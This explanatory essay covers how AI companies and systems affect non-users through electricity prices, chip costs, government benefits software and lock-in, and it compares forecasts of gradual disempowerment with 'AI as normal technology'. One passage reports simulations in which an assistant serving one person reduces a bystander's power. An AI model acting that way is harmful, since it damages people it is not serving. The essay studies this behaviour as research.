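# How leading AI companies and their systems come to influence people who do not use them

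## Who counts as a non-user, and what counts as influence

Generative artificial intelligence (AI) is software that learns from very large collections of data to produce text, images, computer code or actions. A few companies build the most capable versions, and their decisions affect people who have never used the software as well as their customers. Electric utilities serve data centres, the warehouses of computers on which AI runs, from the same grid as households. Welfare offices use AI to check claims, and search engines place machine-written answers above their links. Economists, lawyers, philosophers and computer scientists have each studied some of these effects, usually under separate names such as externalities, structural power or stakeholder participation. Much of their work bears on how far the makers of AI can alter the circumstances of people who never chose to deal with them.

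Suppose a retired woman in West Virginia receives food assistance and has never opened a chatbot. AI can still affect her in several ways over a week in which she makes no decisions about it. The supply charge on her electricity bill depends on a market run by PJM Interconnection, which R Street Institute's *Anatomy of a Pennsylvania Electricity Bill* (2026) describes as the grid operator for 13 states and the District of Columbia. Data centres anywhere in that region can push the charge up. A new phone costs more because phone makers compete with data centres for memory chips and, according to Marketplace's *AI infrastructure is making smartphones pricier* (2026), only a handful of companies make those chips. When she searches for a bus timetable, the page opens with a summary written by a language model (a program that generates text). Her claim for food assistance goes to a state office,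 and Blake's *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift* names West Virginia, Michigan and Nevada among the states that have invested in AI to analyse cases and flag problems. Her laptop installs a security update, which may repair a flaw that an AI model found.

### Three groups of non-users

A non-user is a person who has not chosen to use an AI product in the setting under discussion, whether or not AI affects them there. The same person can therefore be a user in one setting and a non-user in another. A programmer who works with a chatbot all day is a non-user when a landlord runs her rental application through an AI scoring system.

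Some non-users have never used AI, or hardly ever. Zhou, Gligorić and colleagues (2025), in *Attention to Non-Adopters*, set the cutoff at using a chatbot about once every couple of months. They interviewed 23 such people across nine US states and found that many wanted to learn but had nobody to show them. Others abstain on purpose. In the Italian survey behind *Generative AI Practices, Literacy, and Divides* (2025), deliberate abstainers outnumbered people who lacked the knowledge or skill by about three to two. These reasons matter a good deal to chatbot designers, but they don't change how AI affects a non-user's power bill.

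Other people encounter AI inside a product they use for something else, such as a search engine or a phone keyboard. Zhou and colleagues wanted to study intentional use, so they exclude these encounters, naming text completion and search summaries as examples. Someone may read AI-written text every day and sincerely tell a pollster that she has never used AI. If she knows about the search summaries and leaves them on when she could switch them off, whether she still counts as a non-user is a matter of judgement. The case for counting her as one gets weaker as the setting gets easier to find.

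Finally, non-users include people on whom others use AI. *Towards An Automated AI Act FRIA Tool That Can Reuse GDPR's DPIA* (2025), a proposal for helping organisations with the rights assessments in the European Union's AI Act, gives the example of an automated passport gate. The immigration officer who oversees the gate is the user, and the passenger who goes through it is the "AI subject". *Legally-Informed Explainable AI* (2025) has a similar category of "decision subjects", people directly subject to the decisions of an AI system or of someone who relies on one. Developers, users and deployers (the organisations that use a system on other people) sometimes use the system's opacity to evade liability, which leaves the decision subject without recourse.

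The woman in West Virginia belongs to all three groups if her state's software checks her claim. She pays more for power and her phone, however, because AI companies are buying the same things she buys, and this can happen without any AI system handling information about her.

### Secondary stakeholders

Organisational studies has a related idea, the stakeholder, which in the wide sense means anyone who can affect or be affected by what a firm does. Scholars distinguish primary stakeholders, whom the firm affects directly, from secondary stakeholders, whose relation to it is less clear. *Secondary Stakeholders in AI* (Ajmani, Abdelkadir and Chancellor, 2025) applies this distinction to AI, where secondary stakeholders are people who influence AI systems broadly but have no direct contract with one. An example is a volunteer who moderates an online forum whose posts developers use to train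 models, but who has no contract with those developers.

Ajmani and colleagues describe what such people need to participate meaningfully as a ladder of three rungs, adapted from Sherry Arnstein's 1969 ladder of citizen participation. The lowest rung is informedness, which means having enough information and understanding to decide whether to take part. The second is consent, which means being able to agree or refuse without coercion, and agreement without information does not count. The highest is agency, the capacity to shape the outcome of their participation. Each rung requires the one below it.

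The interviews, with 12 researchers, developers, activists and data workers, show people with different degrees of information and choice. A volunteer moderator whom the study calls Sabrina knew that companies trained language models on her platform, and she objected. She was informed but had not consented, and could only put up with it or leave a community she cared about. Fiona, a paid content moderator, agreed to a job that recruiters described as slightly challenging, then had to watch gruesome videos of the war in her home country. Another interviewee, who annotates therapy material for a mental-health company, was better off because she can turn down a distressing session and ask for a different one. Practitioners who wanted to ask permission said that the consent forms they use with research participants don't work for everyone whose material is in a dataset.

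Secondary stakeholders and non-users overlap only in part. Ajmani and colleagues recruited people who had worked on AI, campaigned about it or contributed data to it in the previous two years, so the interviews offer little evidence about, say, a pensioner whom AI affects through her power bill. Their definition of a secondary stakeholder also requires some influence on AI systems, which she may not have. She is closer to the "indirect stakeholder" of value-sensitive design, an approach to building technology around human values. An indirect stakeholder is someone a system can affect even if she never interacts with it.

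The ladder is still useful for her. A claimant whose case a program has flagged may not know that a program was involved, could not have refused, and may have no way to correct the result. Efforts to give the public a say in AI often miss her too. Young (2025) observes in *Participatory AI?* that some projects consult users and others consult a random sample of the population, and that random sampling can dilute the concerns of those with the most at stake.

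### Leading AI actors and their routes

A leading AI actor is a company, a state or an AI system at or near the front in capability or scale. This includes developers of the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Cloud companies, which rent out computing power, count even if they train no leading model, because developers and public bodies depend on their machines. According to *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026), a few firms can shape the conditions in which others use AI through their control of computing, cloud services, data, models, software ecosystems and distribution. States also count, whether they buy, regulate or build AI.

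An AI system acting without instruction is an unusual case. Lazar's philosophical essay on power and AI, *Automatic Authorities* (2024), offers a rough test. If a system can substantially affect someone, could have done otherwise and is not under anybody else's effective control, it very likely has power over that person. This does not imply that the system is conscious. A program that only applies fixed rules is a tool, and the power belongs to whoever put it in place. Even a modest system can affect outsiders. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a software agent that orders supplies. Its order changes a rival's revenue and, if the item is safety-critical, the risk to workers, though neither the rival nor the workers helped authorise it.

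A pathway is the chain of steps from an AI actor's decision to a change in a non-user's situation. Four routes matter most:

1. Infrastructure: AI companies draw on the same grid and other shared facilities as everyone else, and their demand alters the price or supply that remains for the rest.
2. Platforms: a company that already runs a search engine, social network or operating system inserts AI between people and what they came for.
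3. Government purchasing: a public body buys an AI system and applies it to residents, who cannot take their business to another government.
4. Supply chains: AI changes the cost, availability or security of a component that other firms build into their products, and the buyers of those products inherit the change.

The benefits claim shows how long a pathway can be. Under a new federal law, Blake reports, most states with payment error rates of at least 6% will eventually have to pay part of the cost of food assistance, which gives them a reason to buy error-checking software. A vendor sells the software, a developer may supply the vendor with the model, and a caseworker reads the flag. A change to the model could lead to a letter asking a claimant for more documents, without the developer hearing of it. Marketplace's *States are betting on AI to catch SNAP errors* (2026) describes the application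 process as full of confusion and accidental mistakes, so the flag may mean little.

### Telling an effect from influence

Practical influence is the ability to change, by one's own choices, what other people can do, must pay or are told, with or without legal authority over them. It is close to what philosophers call "power over". Lazar says one agent has power over another when it can get them to do what they would not otherwise do, by affecting their prospects, their options, or their beliefs and desires. Social structures (networks of roles, norms and incentives) also shape lives, and some theorists call this power too. Lazar reserves the word for agents, arguing that other concepts describe the effects of structures well enough. On this usage, AI can leave a person worse off without any AI company having power over them.

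Four questions help to tell the two situations apart.

1. Reach: does the effect get to non-users?
2. Steering: can the actor change it by its own choice?
3. Exit: can the non-user avoid it at a bearable cost?
4. Attribution: is it due to one actor or to the whole industry?

AI companies' demand for memory chips affects non-users by raising the price of phones. Counterpoint Research's *Global Existing Smartphone Prices Climb About 15% in 2026* (2026) records increases in every region it covers. No single AI company can do much to steer those prices, because if one cancelled its chip orders, its rivals would probably take them. Phone makers have more control, and as of September 2026 Apple was holding iPhone prices steady. Buyers can partly avoid the increase by waiting or choosing a refurbished phone, and many do. Electricity customers have less choice. Sherman's *Data centers and your electric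 bills* (2026), written for an Illinois consumer group, points out that a town that blocks a data centre still shares in the cost, because utilities spread delivery costs over their whole territory and auctions for reserve power cover several states. The demand that raises phone prices comes from the industry as a whole, so although the increase affects phone buyers, it doesn't give any one AI company influence over them.

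Suppose a developer has trained a model that is unusually good at finding flaws in software, and draws up a list of the organisations that may use it first. The reach is wide, since a bank or hospital on the list can repair its systems early, which protects customers who have never heard of the model. Steering is complete because the developer alone wrote the list and can add to it at any time. A customer of a bank that is not on the list could in principle move her account, but she is unlikely to know the list exists. This is influence, even if the developer decided wisely and meant well. The developer's influence would shrink if a competitor released an equally good model to everyone a few months later, so the answer to the steering question can change over time.

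Lazar describes an actual decision of this kind from outside generative AI. During the COVID-19 pandemic, contact-tracing apps could work properly on iPhones and Android phones only through a Bluetooth protocol that Apple and Google had developed. The two companies chose a decentralised design, which protected privacy but could not feed into health authorities' manual tracing. Lazar does not judge whether they struck the right balance. He objects that the decision was for public health authorities to make. It also affected people who had never installed the app, to the extent that they relied on manual tracing, which a different design might have strengthened.

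Some would draw the line between effect and influence elsewhere. Susan Strange, a scholar of international political economy, wrote of "structural power", the power to shape the frameworks within which others act, and *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime* (2026) applies the idea to the control of AI infrastructure and finance. A follower of Strange might say that AI companies do have power over the phone buyer, because together they have remade the market she buys in. But if the companies are rivals with no common plan, their combined effect is not a choice that any one of them could reverse. A company that bought a third of the world's memory chips could probably move the price alone, however, and several companies could do the same by coordinating their orders. Influence also does not have to be large for each person. In Lazar's example, an actor that can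 shift every voter by a fraction of a percent has a great deal of power over an evenly divided electorate, though very little over any one voter.

### Kinds of evidence and their weaknesses

Theory can identify a mechanism without showing how large its effect is. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes costs that AI may impose on third parties and the obstacles to measuring them. Privacy loss, for instance, is hard to value and often stays hidden until someone misuses the data. Economic historians can better estimate the size of effects, since those of railways or electrification have had time to show, but they then have to argue that AI resembles these technologies.

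Surveys and usage data can count non-users only if researchers can find them, and non-users are rare among the online crowdworkers who supply answers for much academic research. Zhou and colleagues note that 5% of US online crowdworkers had never used a chat model, while 66% of Americans had never used ChatGPT. Supply-chain maps show which firms depend on which, and therefore where a supplier could put pressure on a customer. They don't show whether a supplier has ever done so or how quickly the customer could find a replacement.

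Price studies can capture effects on many people, but they are weak at attributing those effects to a particular company. The percentages they report also depend heavily on which total the analyst uses. *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs* (Howland, 2026) reports that PJM's market monitor linked data centres to nearly half of the charges from four capacity auctions, which secure reserve power. *Data center load made up 9% of PJM wholesale costs* (Howland, 2026) reports that the monitor's figure was 9% of all wholesale power costs for 2026 so far. Experiments give the best evidence that one company's change caused a change in what people read or did, because the researcher controls the comparison. However, they tend to be short, and the product may be different a year later.

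A person has to suspect a decision before she can contest it through an audit or a lawsuit. Even then, *Legally-Informed Explainable AI* warns that her lawyer may be unable to audit the system or understand the raw results. A complaint also remains an allegation until a court rules on it. Government contracts can show who could refuse whom, and on what terms, but the parties often keep those terms confidential, and a single dispute may not be typical.

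Incident reports cover harms and near misses that somebody noticed and made public. In some cases the only account comes from the company responsible. The totals also depend on the rules for counting victims. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 AI incidents, records the type of subject "most directly harmed", such as an individual, a group or an organisation. If an attack on a utility later raised its customers' bills, the study would count the utility as the victim but not the customers.

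## Theories of how dependence spreads to people outside the deal

Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, treated power as a property of a relationship, since a person may dominate one neighbour and defer to another. He therefore thought sociologists were wrong to study power in a town by ranking its residents from most to least powerful. A's power over B equals B's dependence on A, or P(AB) = D(BA). B's dependence rises with how much B wants something that A controls, and falls as B finds it easier to get the same thing elsewhere. A home builder who badly wants a loan depends on her lender, but less so if three other lenders would offer similar terms. Emerson measured power by the resistance A could overcome, so the lender has power over the builder even when it demands nothing.

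Dependence usually runs both ways, and Emerson listed four changes that would balance a relationship in which B depends more on A than A does on B. B can want less of what A offers, or find another source. A can want more from B, for instance because B confers status. Or the weaker parties can combine so that A has nobody else to turn to, as workers do in a union. Emerson also noticed that one relationship can alter another. A child who makes a second friend needs the first one less, and gradually gets his way more often with that first friend. A software developer with a thousand customers is in much the same position with each of them.

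### A deployer in the middle

A non-user often has no relationship with the developer. The developer supplies a deployer, such as a bank or a benefits office, and the deployer deals with her. The developer has little power over her by this route if she can easily leave the deployer or the deployer can easily leave the developer. A bank customer who learns of a problem can move her account, but someone claiming food assistance can't take her claim to another state's office, so her protection depends on what the office can do.

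Suppose the office checks 50,000 claims a year with software built on one developer's model. The developer updates the model, which now wrongly flags an extra 1,000 claims a year. Each wrong flag costs the office $60 in staff time and the claimant $300 in late payments and missed work. The update therefore costs the office $60,000 a year and the claimants $300,000. Whether the office puts up with this depends on the price of switching to another model, spread over the years of the contract:

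- If switching costs $40,000 a year, the office leaves, and the claimants escape without having done anything.
- If it costs $200,000, the office stays. The update does $360,000 of harm in total, but most of it falls on people outside the contract.
- If it costs $500,000, even an office that cared as much about the claimants' money as about its own would stay.

The claimant can stop depending on the vendor only if the office does, and the office may not count her losses when it decides whether to switch. A legislature could help her by making it cheaper for the office to switch, for example by requiring vendors to hand over data in a standard format. It could also make the office compensate people for wrongful delays, so that some of the $300,000 would come out of the office's own budget.

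The office may lack alternatives even when it can choose among many rival models. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* points out that several models may depend on the same cloud provider or chip supplier, and that customers adapt their data, security procedures and staff skills to one provider's products. If one model gets a bad update, rival models on the same cloud are real alternatives, but they don't help if the cloud company raises its prices or suspends the office's account.

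An open-weight model would remove the danger in this example, because anyone can download its trained parameters and run them without the maker's continuing permission. The office could keep the old version for as long as it liked. But the office would still need machines and people to run the model, and for many public bodies that means renting from a cloud company.

Companies also depend on governments for building permits, contracts and legal protection. Marciniak's article on concentration describes how Chile's Second Environmental Court required the assessment of a planned data centre in Cerrillos to consider climate effects. But a company that can build in any of ten countries depends little on each of them, which limits each government's power over it and gives governments a reason to coordinate.

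### Tipping and lock-in

One economic explanation for why a deployer's alternatives may dwindle over time is that many products, such as telephones, benefit each user more as the number of other users grows (Katz and Shapiro, 1985, *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility*). The effect can also be indirect, as when a popular computer attracts more software. The article *Path dependence* gives the example of a railway track gauge, which is worth more to a railway company if more connecting lines use it.

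A small example shows how such a market can tip. Suppose a document system costs each office $50 a month. It is worth $20 a month to an office on its own, plus $1 for each percentage point of offices that use it, so users break even when 30% of offices have it. At 25%, each user loses $5 a month, and offices drop out until none are left. At 35%, each user gains $5 a month, and others join until every office has it. A supplier that can afford to give the system away at first can get past 30%. Once every office uses it, the supplier could charge almost $120 a month before any one office would be better off leaving alone.

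Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, studied competition between technologies that improve as more people adopt them. In a simple numerical illustration of his result, customers arrive one at a time in random order. Half of them value technology A 2 points above technology B, and half have the opposite preference, but each earlier adopter of a technology adds 0.1 points to its value. At first people choose according to taste, and the lead shifts back and forth at random. When one technology gets 20 customers ahead, its lead is worth 2 points, which cancels out the other group's preference. If people who are indifferent follow the crowd, every later customer chooses the leader. Reaching that lead takes 400 arrivals on average, and the winner depends on chance.

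Arthur concluded that an economy can become locked in to a technology that may not be the efficient one, and that ordinary taxes or subsidies may not easily displace it. In his earlier working paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, he stressed that small events do not always average out. Expectations can strengthen lock-in, because people who think a technology will win have a reason to choose it now.

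The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis doubted that markets often get locked in to inferior technology. They argued that if a better technology exists and the gains from switching exceed the costs, somebody can make money by arranging the switch. The better technology's owner can offer discounts, make it compatible with the old one or pay customers' switching costs. Their paper *The Fable of the Keys* (1990) disputed the most popular example of lock-in, the QWERTY keyboard, arguing that the evidence for a better layout was weak.

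This is a good reply when the people who suffer from the inferior product are its customers, but it is much less reassuring for non-users. In the benefits example, a rival vendor could offer to pay the office's switching costs and recover the money from the office's savings. However, the office would save only $60,000 a year. The claimants would save $300,000, but the vendor cannot charge them for it, so a worthwhile switch may not happen.

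### When other people's use makes non-use worse

In the examples of network effects so far, a person who stays out only misses a benefit. Sometimes she ends up worse off than if the product had never existed. Imagine a city with a fixed number of flats to let and an AI tool that applies for every suitable flat within seconds. It costs $10 a month. To a renter whose rivals all apply by hand, the advantage is worth $30 a month. If s is the share of renters who use the tool, then:

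- Utility of using: U(s) = 30(1 − s) − 10
- Utility of not using: V(s) = −30s

Each utility is in dollars a month, relative to a city where nobody has the tool. A user has an advantage only over renters who apply by hand, so that advantage shrinks as s rises. A non-user loses out to every renter who has the tool. Because the tool creates no flats, the gains and losses across all renters cancel out, except for the subscriptions.

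| Share of renters using the tool | Using | Not using |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20 | 0 |
| 25% | 12.50 | −7.50 |
| 50% | 5 | −15 |
| 75% | −2.50 | −22.50 |
| 100% | −10 | −30 |

Using the tool always leaves a renter $20 better off than not using it, so every renter who can subscribe does. They then have the same chance of a flat as before, but each is $10 worse off than if nobody had subscribed. A renter who cancels alone loses $30 instead of $10. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each person's best choice leaves everybody worse off. A renter who can't use the tool, because she has no smartphone or doesn't read the language, also loses $30.

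Now suppose that landlords respond to the flood by giving handwritten applications less attention as more renters use the tool. This costs a non-user up to another $20, so her utility becomes −50s. Once everyone has subscribed, the company can raise the price from $10 to $40 and no renter will cancel on her own, even though nobody would have been the first to subscribe at $40. At that price, half the renters would have to quit together before the rest found it worthwhile to follow. In Emerson's terms, renters have become more dependent on the company because the handwritten route has closed.

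Competition would prevent the price rise. If ten companies sold similar tools, or someone released a free open-weight version, the price would fall towards the cost of running them. Lower prices would help subscribers, but they would also attract more users, and the non-user's loss depends on how many people use such tools, whoever makes them. With ten rivals, no company could protect her by withdrawing its product, so her loss comes from the industry as a whole rather than from one company's influence. The city could protect her by limiting how many applications each renter may send, or by making landlords draw lots.

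The harm to non-users depends largely on how much of a product's benefit its users take from other people. If the tool also matched renters to more suitable flats, and this was worth $15 a month to each user, each would be $5 a month better off when everyone used it than when nobody did. A person who uses AI to translate a letter from her doctor takes nothing from anyone. An experiment on social media has measured harm to non-users directly, but its result may not apply to every use of AI.

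Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, expect that avoiding AI will also put people at a disadvantage in cultural life. If much of what people read, discuss and enjoy comes through AI systems, someone who avoids those systems loses contact with other people. People might even need an AI intermediary to take part in some areas of culture, much as they now need lawyers to deal with the courts. Keeping one's own data private can also do less good if enough other people let a company study their behaviour, because the company can then infer similar things about those who share very little.

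An AI assistant can harm a bystander without any ill will or competition over flats or jobs. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) reports simulations in a grid world where an assistant helps one person while another is present. The share of generated settings in which the assistant reduced the bystander's power to affect events ranged from 27%, when it tried to maximize the user's own power to act, to 96%, when a capable assistant worked out the user's goal and pursued it. More capable assistants did not always do more harm. A grid world can't show how often this happens in a city, but the gap suggests that a developer's choice of objective can matter a great deal to people the assistant isn't serving.

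### Political accounts of the same dependence

Emerson's theory concerns parties who want something from each other. In *States and Markets* (1988), Strange contrasted structural power with "relational power", the ability to make another party do what it otherwise would not. She argued that structural power comes from control over security, production, credit and knowledge. A bank that refuses a loan uses relational power, whereas those who decide what makes a borrower creditworthy have structural power. An AI vendor would have some structural power if its software determined what counted as a suspicious claim in forty benefits offices.

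Structural power can be a loose idea, since almost any large firm shapes the conditions in which others live. Marciniak, who calls it private governance, defines its limits more clearly. A company's decisions pose the greatest risk to people's rights when the service matters to economic or social life, the provider is hard to replace, its decisions are opaque and nobody can get them effectively reviewed. An investigator could check each condition in a particular case, and governments can act on them, for instance through the rights assessments in the European Union's AI Act.

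David Grewal's *Network Power* (2008) fits the renters' case more closely. Grewal studied shared standards, such as the English language in international business. Each person who adopts a standard may do so freely, but the adoptions together remove the alternatives, and those who come last have no acceptable way to refuse. Grewal therefore doubts that their formal consent means much. He adds that a standard puts less pressure on people if it is compatible with its rivals, because nobody has to abandon those rivals to use it. For example, an office that accepts both paper and online forms leaves the non-user no worse off. Philosophers such as Lazar, who reserve the word "power" for agents, would say that a standard nobody controls has effects but no power. If one company owns the standard and can change it, the company has influence over latecomers on either view.

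Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman argue in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019) that many international networks run through a few hubs, and that a state with legal authority over a hub can use it to gather information or cut others off. In 2012 SWIFT, the Belgian service that carries payment messages between banks, disconnected Iranian banks under European sanctions and American pressure. This made trade harder even for Iranians who had never heard of SWIFT. A government with authority over a large cloud company or chip designer might similarly cut off a foreign hospital that depends on that company. State power over AI firms can therefore harm non-users as well as help them, because the state may not be their own.

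Cutting off access to AI can become less effective with use, because a country that has been cut off once, or has seen it happen to a neighbour, has reason to find other suppliers. Emerson said that finding other suppliers is one of the changes that would make a relationship more equal. Open-weight models make this easier, since no government can recall copies that people have already downloaded. They help less against a state that controls the supply of chips.

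Philip Pettit's theory of domination concerns power that someone holds over others, even if they never use it. In *Republicanism* (1997), he argues that a slave with a kind master is unfree even if the master never interferes, because the master could interfere whenever he pleased. Pettit therefore rejects the view that freedom is just the absence of interference. Suppose a developer's contract lets it withdraw its model from a benefits office at a week's notice, for any reason, and the office has no substitute. The claimants are then exposed to the developer's discretion, even if it behaves impeccably for ten years and an audit of its conduct finds nothing wrong.

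Thomas Simpson objects in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* (2017) that Pettit's view makes domination so common that nobody could ever be free, because any large enough group could band together and overpower a person. Pettit counts power as domination only when the people subject to it don't control it, and laws, courts and contracts can give them that control. In the example, a clause requiring a year's notice and good cause for withdrawal would remove most of the problem without changing anything the developer has done. The theory is therefore most useful for reading contracts and laws, and of little use for estimating harm. A worried office might even spend more guarding against a withdrawal that never happens than the withdrawal would have cost.

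### Two opposed forecasts

These theories describe mechanisms but leave open how far the effects will go. Kulveit and colleagues think people could eventually lose all influence over their economies, cultures and states. They argue that these systems serve people tolerably well partly because they depend on people. Citizens steer them openly through voting and what they buy, but much of the alignment comes from firms needing workers and governments needing taxpayers, soldiers and clerks. Labour has received about 60% of US national income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of it. If AI can do most work better and more cheaply, employers who keep people on will lose to those who don't. Governments that live on taxes from AI profits will have less reason to please their citizens, as has happened in some states that live on oil. All this could happen without any AI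 system seeking power or any company planning it.

This is Emerson's equation applied to whole societies. Citizens still depend on the state, but it depends less and less on them. For the same reason, Kulveit and colleagues are wary of taxing AI companies to pay everyone an income. People would have money to spend, but they would rely on the state for it and would no longer be its main source of revenue. Someone who declined to use AI would be no better protected than anyone else. People may come under pressure well before AI can replace them. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) argues that human workers will probably compete first with teams of people and AI assistants, so a translator who works without AI could lose her clients to one who uses it.

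The weakest step in the argument is the claim that people lose political influence once the economy no longer needs them. Retired people do no paid work, yet they vote and politicians court them. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that pensioners live under institutions that grew up when states needed most adults, and that these institutions may decay once that need has gone. Oil states give that answer some support, though many of them never had strong democratic institutions to lose. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that scenarios of this kind also assume uninterrupted technical progress in AI.

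Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, expect large changes too, but over decades. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, and treat the invention of methods, the development of products and their adoption as separate stages, each with its own speed limit. A better model can appear suddenly, but a hospital must still change its procedures, train its staff and satisfy its regulator to use it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), medical AI that matches human diagnosis in research often needs another three to five years before widespread use, while coding assistants became common among programmers within one to four years.

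Both sides can cite adoption figures. Anthropic (2025) reports that 40% of US employees used AI at work, twice the share of two years earlier, and that AI reached in two years a level of adoption that took the internet about five. Slides by Narayanan also show 40% of US adults using generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, he and Kapoor add that nearly a year after ChatGPT gained slower "thinking" models, fewer than 1% of its users used them on a given day. These figures are from 2025 or earlier and AI has improved a great deal since, but people can still have a tool without relying on it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) concludes that current measures fit either view, since a technology that will change the economy can have little visible effect while firms are still reorganising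 around it.

Slow diffusion would protect non-users from only some of AI's effects. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI's benefits and risks arise when people deploy it, which leaves time to shape them. This is plausible for decisions about public benefits or medical care. But a data centre can raise its neighbours' electricity bills while it is training a model that nobody uses yet. Slow adoption therefore does little for people affected through the power grid, at least until slow sales discourage companies from building more data centres.

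Narayanan and Kapoor have not changed their position much. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly and still think that people and organisations will set the pace of social change. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) allows for an exception if there is a discontinuity, such as AI systems that improve themselves.

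For non-users the two forecasts imply different things that researchers could check over the next ten years or so:

| What to measure | If gradual disempowerment is right | If AI is a normal technology |
|---|---|---|
| Ways to deal with offices, banks and employers without AI | They close, or become slower and dearer | Laws, liability and habit keep most of them open for years |
| Labour's share of national income | It falls steadily while the economy grows | Jobs change, but most households still live on wages |
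| Non-users' situation after a jump in AI capability | It worsens as competitors rush to adopt | It changes little at first, and last in regulated sectors |
| Governments that rely more on taxes from AI profits | They concede less to their residents | Voters and courts still change how officials use AI |

Labour's share of income moves slowly and for many reasons, including trade and tax policy, so a fall of two or three points would settle little. Researchers could get an answer sooner by tracking each year how many benefits offices still let a claimant speak to a person who can change the decision, and how long claimants have to wait. If the number of such offices fell quickly even where the law guarantees that conversation, it would be early evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor, who rely on institutions like these to slow AI down.

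## The historical record: railways, electricity, cars and the telegraph

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to change society slowly, partly because electricity did. Economists have measured how long such inventions took to spread, using data that cover two centuries and most of the world. But their figures describe countries, and a country can have plenty of railways while many of its people never board a train. Individual cases, most of them American, better show how a new technology affected people who never used it.

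### How long technologies took to arrive

An adoption lag is the time between a technology's invention and its first use in a given country. Dates of first use, such as the opening of a country's first railway, are not available for every technology and country, so Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, inferred them from how use grew afterwards. They studied 15 technologies in 166 countries and found an average lag of 45 years, with shorter lags for newer technologies.

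Their method relies on the fact that use of a new technology tends to grow quickly at first and then more slowly. In simplified form, they fitted this curve:

log(use) = a + bt + c × ln(t − τ − D)

Here t is the year, τ is the year of invention and D is the lag, so t − τ − D is the number of years the country has had the technology. If c is 1 and τ is 1900, then in 1950 a country with a lag of 10 years has had the technology for 40 years, and the last term adds 1/40, or 2.5 percentage points, to that year's growth. A country with a lag of 40 years has had it for 10 years, so the term adds 10 percentage points. A steeper curve at the same date therefore points to a later arrival. The full equation also allows for national income, since richer countries buy more of most things.

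In an earlier draft, Comin and Hobijn (2008) gave the example of steam and motor ships, whose invention they dated to an American patent of 1788. Their curves implied adoption in 1813 in the United States, 1868 in Argentina, 1901 in Japan and 1959 in Nigeria. These dates do not mark when each country got its first steamship. Japanese companies were running steamers by the 1870s, and the model fits Japan badly because the Second World War destroyed almost all of its merchant fleet. Only 836 of the 1,278 pairs of a country and a technology gave usable estimates, and most of the others implied that a country had adopted a technology more than ten years before its invention.

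In *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, Comin and Mestieri (2017; journal version 2018) added a second measure, intensity of use, which is how heavily a country uses a technology once it has arrived. In the equation above, it comes from a, the height of the curve. Across 25 technologies and 139 countries, the average lag was 42 years. Lags shrank by about 0.8% for each later year of invention in Western countries and by 1.1% elsewhere, so the rest of the world was catching up in how soon it got new technologies. But its intensity of use relative to Western countries fell by about 0.5% for each later year of invention.

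| Technology | Invention date used | Average lag (years) | Intensity in the average country (Western level = 100%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Railway freight | 1825 | 69 | 72% |
| Telegraph | 1835 | 46 | 71% |
| Electricity | 1882 | 47 | 48% |
| Cars | 1885 | 36 | 27% |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 | 47% |

These differences may have had a large effect on incomes. Western countries were 1.9 times as rich per person as the rest in 1820 and 7.2 times as rich in 2000. In Comin and Mestieri's model, the spread of technology alone would have multiplied the gap by 2.9, compared with an actual factor of 3.9. But the intensity figures don't show how many people lacked a technology. A country where half the households use electricity has the same figure as one where every household uses half as much. A low figure also doesn't mean that people without electricity were worse off than before anyone had it.

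In *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, a World Intellectual Property Organization working paper, Fink, Menéndez and Raffo extended the data to 31 technologies and found a more hopeful pattern for the newest. The average lag for 4G mobile networks was only two years, and developing economies reached 135% of the intensity of advanced ones. But the 4G data count people who live within reach of a signal, whether or not they have a phone. The same calculation for mobile phones gives 43%. Treating access to a chatbot as use of one can similarly overstate the spread of AI.

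### Why factories waited for electricity

A country can also have a technology for decades before gaining much from it. In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economic historian Paul David compared the computers of his day, which seemed to do little for productivity, with electric power around 1900. Thomas Edison built generating stations in New York and London in 1881, but electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1900, according to the BBC's *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?*

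A steam-powered factory typically had one large engine that turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried the motion to the machines. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes how, between 1880 and 1930, manufacturers replaced this arrangement with electric motors that drove individual machines. Many spent years at an intermediate stage, using several motors that each turned a shaft for a group of machines and leaving the rest of the factory unchanged. This saved some energy, but the machines still had to stand where the shafts ran.

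David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, explain that the large gains from electricity came when each machine had its own motor. Owners could then build light single-storey factories, arrange the machines in the order of the work and shut down one department without stopping the others. But a factory designed for steam often still worked well enough that replacing it didn't pay. Many owners waited until the 1920s, when power was cheaper and investment was booming. Electricity's share of factory power rose from just over 50% in 1919 to nearly 80% in 1929. Manufacturing productivity, meaning output for a given amount of labour and capital, grew by more than 5% a year during that decade, after growing by less than 1% a year for about three decades.

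The improvement reached 13 of 14 industry groups, as one would expect from a general-purpose technology, one that most of the economy uses, that keeps improving and that prompts further inventions. Changes in the labour market also contributed. Mass immigration from Europe had ended, and industrial wages, after allowing for prices, were 50 to 70% higher than ten years earlier, which gave employers another reason to reorganise. David and Wright think electrification and the changes in the labour market reinforced each other.

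A manufacturer who kept his steam engine therefore lost little for thirty years, then probably lost a lot within the next ten. An economist in 1915 who judged electric power by its record so far would have badly underestimated its effect over the next fifteen years. Narayanan and Kapoor may be right that AI will take decades to change most workplaces, but when the change comes, it could still be abrupt for the people who work there.

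### Railway time

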